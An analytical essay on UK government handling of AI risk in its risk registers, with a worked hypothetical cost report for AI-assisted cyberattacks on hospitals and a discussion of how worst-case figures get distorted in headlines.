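The UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change. Its main risk register covers "acute" risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks and explains that the usual assessments of probability and impact are less effective for them because they are systemic and enduring. The entry on AI discusses biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, cyberattacks and a possible arms race. It gives no likelihood or impact score and does not mention loss of control.

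This approach makes sense for job losses, which build up over years and do not need an emergency response. It is less suitable for loss of control, which could begin suddenly. In February 2026 a written parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that a separate AI Risk Register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, did include loss-of-control scenarios. He did not give their likelihood or severity, so outsiders could not use his answer to compare them with a pandemic or a power cut.

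The July 2026 edition of the main register kept AI in the chronic category, but departments must show how AI and other chronic risks could make acute ones worse. The government's guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and possible for less skilled attackers. Officials judge the likelihood of malicious risks over two years. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about 28-fold in those two years, and a scenario written at the start could be badly out of date before the end.

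Officials can also plan with several possible futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* updates an earlier set, built from six critical uncertainties. Using several futures avoids the reliance on one scenario that Birch criticised in the pandemic, but a hospital or power company also needs to know which emergency to prepare for.

A reasonable worst case could help most with AI-assisted attacks and large outages, because organisations can prepare backup systems and trained staff for them. For loss of control, someone would first have to decide what responders should be able to do, such as disconnecting a data centre or tracing copies of a model. Loss of control is already a political priority. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the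 sand*, 2026). A public scenario with a rough likelihood would show organisations what ministers want them to prepare for.

### A hypothetical report on one cyber risk

The 2026 register already contains some of what a good report on an AI-assisted cyberattack would include. In one scenario, destructive malware causes a water company to lose control of its systems, and recovery may take months. Infosecurity Magazine gives the scenario's likelihood as 5–25% and its impact as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths. A central estimate and a percentile would help a company that also has to set a budget and a reserve.

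The following example adds both for a different target, a fictional country's 200 public hospitals. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the report | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Total cost to the hospitals of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2027 |
| Central estimate | Median £40 million; mean £82 million |
| Cautious figure | £290 million, the 95th percentile (5% chance of a higher cost) |
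| Planning scenario | One attack disables patient records at 20 hospitals for three weeks and costs £400 million |
| Likelihood of the scenario | 2% in 2027 for a single attack at least this costly |
| Intended use | Mean for the annual budget, 95th percentile for the shared reserve, scenario for emergency exercises |
| Basis | Judgements of 12 named experts, informed by five years of incident reports |
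| Main assumptions | Hospitals keep their present defences; AI models keep improving at the current rate |
| Next review | 1 July 2027, or sooner if a new model performs much better in hacking tests |

Readers can check whether the entries are consistent. The example uses a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2 on the logarithmic scale, which gives a 2.7% chance that the year's total will exceed £400 million. A single attack that costs this much cannot be more likely than that, so the scenario's 2% likelihood is consistent with the distribution. If the report had given the scenario a 10% likelihood, either that number or the 95th percentile would have been wrong.

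The experiments on weather forecasts suggest repeating the main numbers in a sentence: "The cost is as likely to be above £40 million as below it, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will exceed £290 million." This sentence leaves out the planning scenario because most readers do not have to run an emergency exercise.

One such report would take decades to check, because the cost should exceed the 95th percentile only once in 20 years on average. A government that published 30 of them, for hospitals, banks, ports and so on, should see an average of 1.5 exceedances a year. If the risks were independent and the figures accurate, the chance of five or more in one year would be only 1.6%. But a single powerful model could raise costs in many sectors at once, so five exceedances might have one common cause rather than result from separate errors in the figures. Officials would still have reason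 within a year to review the figures.

### When the cautious figure becomes the headline

Critics could reasonably predict that newspapers would report "AI hackers could cost hospitals £400 million" and leave out the rest, as happened with the 65,000 deaths in the swine flu scenario and the 4,000 deaths a day on the COVID-19 slide. Readers who saw only that headline would anchor on the worst number.

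Publicity for AI risk estimates has already had this problem, in two cases where people close to the research, rather than journalists, chose the striking version. In the Australian study, experts typically answered that wider access to dangerous capabilities would kill 201 to 1,000 people a year, or cost A$2–20 billion, if it caused harm at all. They put the chance of at least moderate harm within five years at 40–50%. But the press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), said the experts' "severe" rating meant that the threat "would kill between 200-1000 Australians per year" or cost billions, without adding that this applied only if harm occurred. The University of Queensland's *Australia's AI safety gap* (2026) built its title around another stark number, 4,000, after comparing expert assessments of AI risk with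 the safety of commercial flights.

Keeping the cautious figure secret is unlikely to prevent such headlines. The Yellowhammer paper and the July 2020 COVID-19 scenario both leaked to the press, and neither included a central estimate to put the alarming numbers in proportion. A publisher who releases both figures can put the central one in the title and the first sentence. A hospital manager who sees the £400 million headline can then look up the £40 million median, and a minister who misquotes the scenario is easier to correct. The experiments provide some support for publishing both figures, since people who saw only a worst case expected more extreme weather than people who also saw a lower bound.

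The reply works well for the hospitals because someone needs the £290 million figure to set a reserve. It works less well for extinction, where no reserve could cover the loss. In the ten-expert example, the 50% answer helps people decide which disagreements to study, but they need to see it with the other nine. A publisher could give the mean first and then list all ten answers, without presenting 50% as an official worst case.
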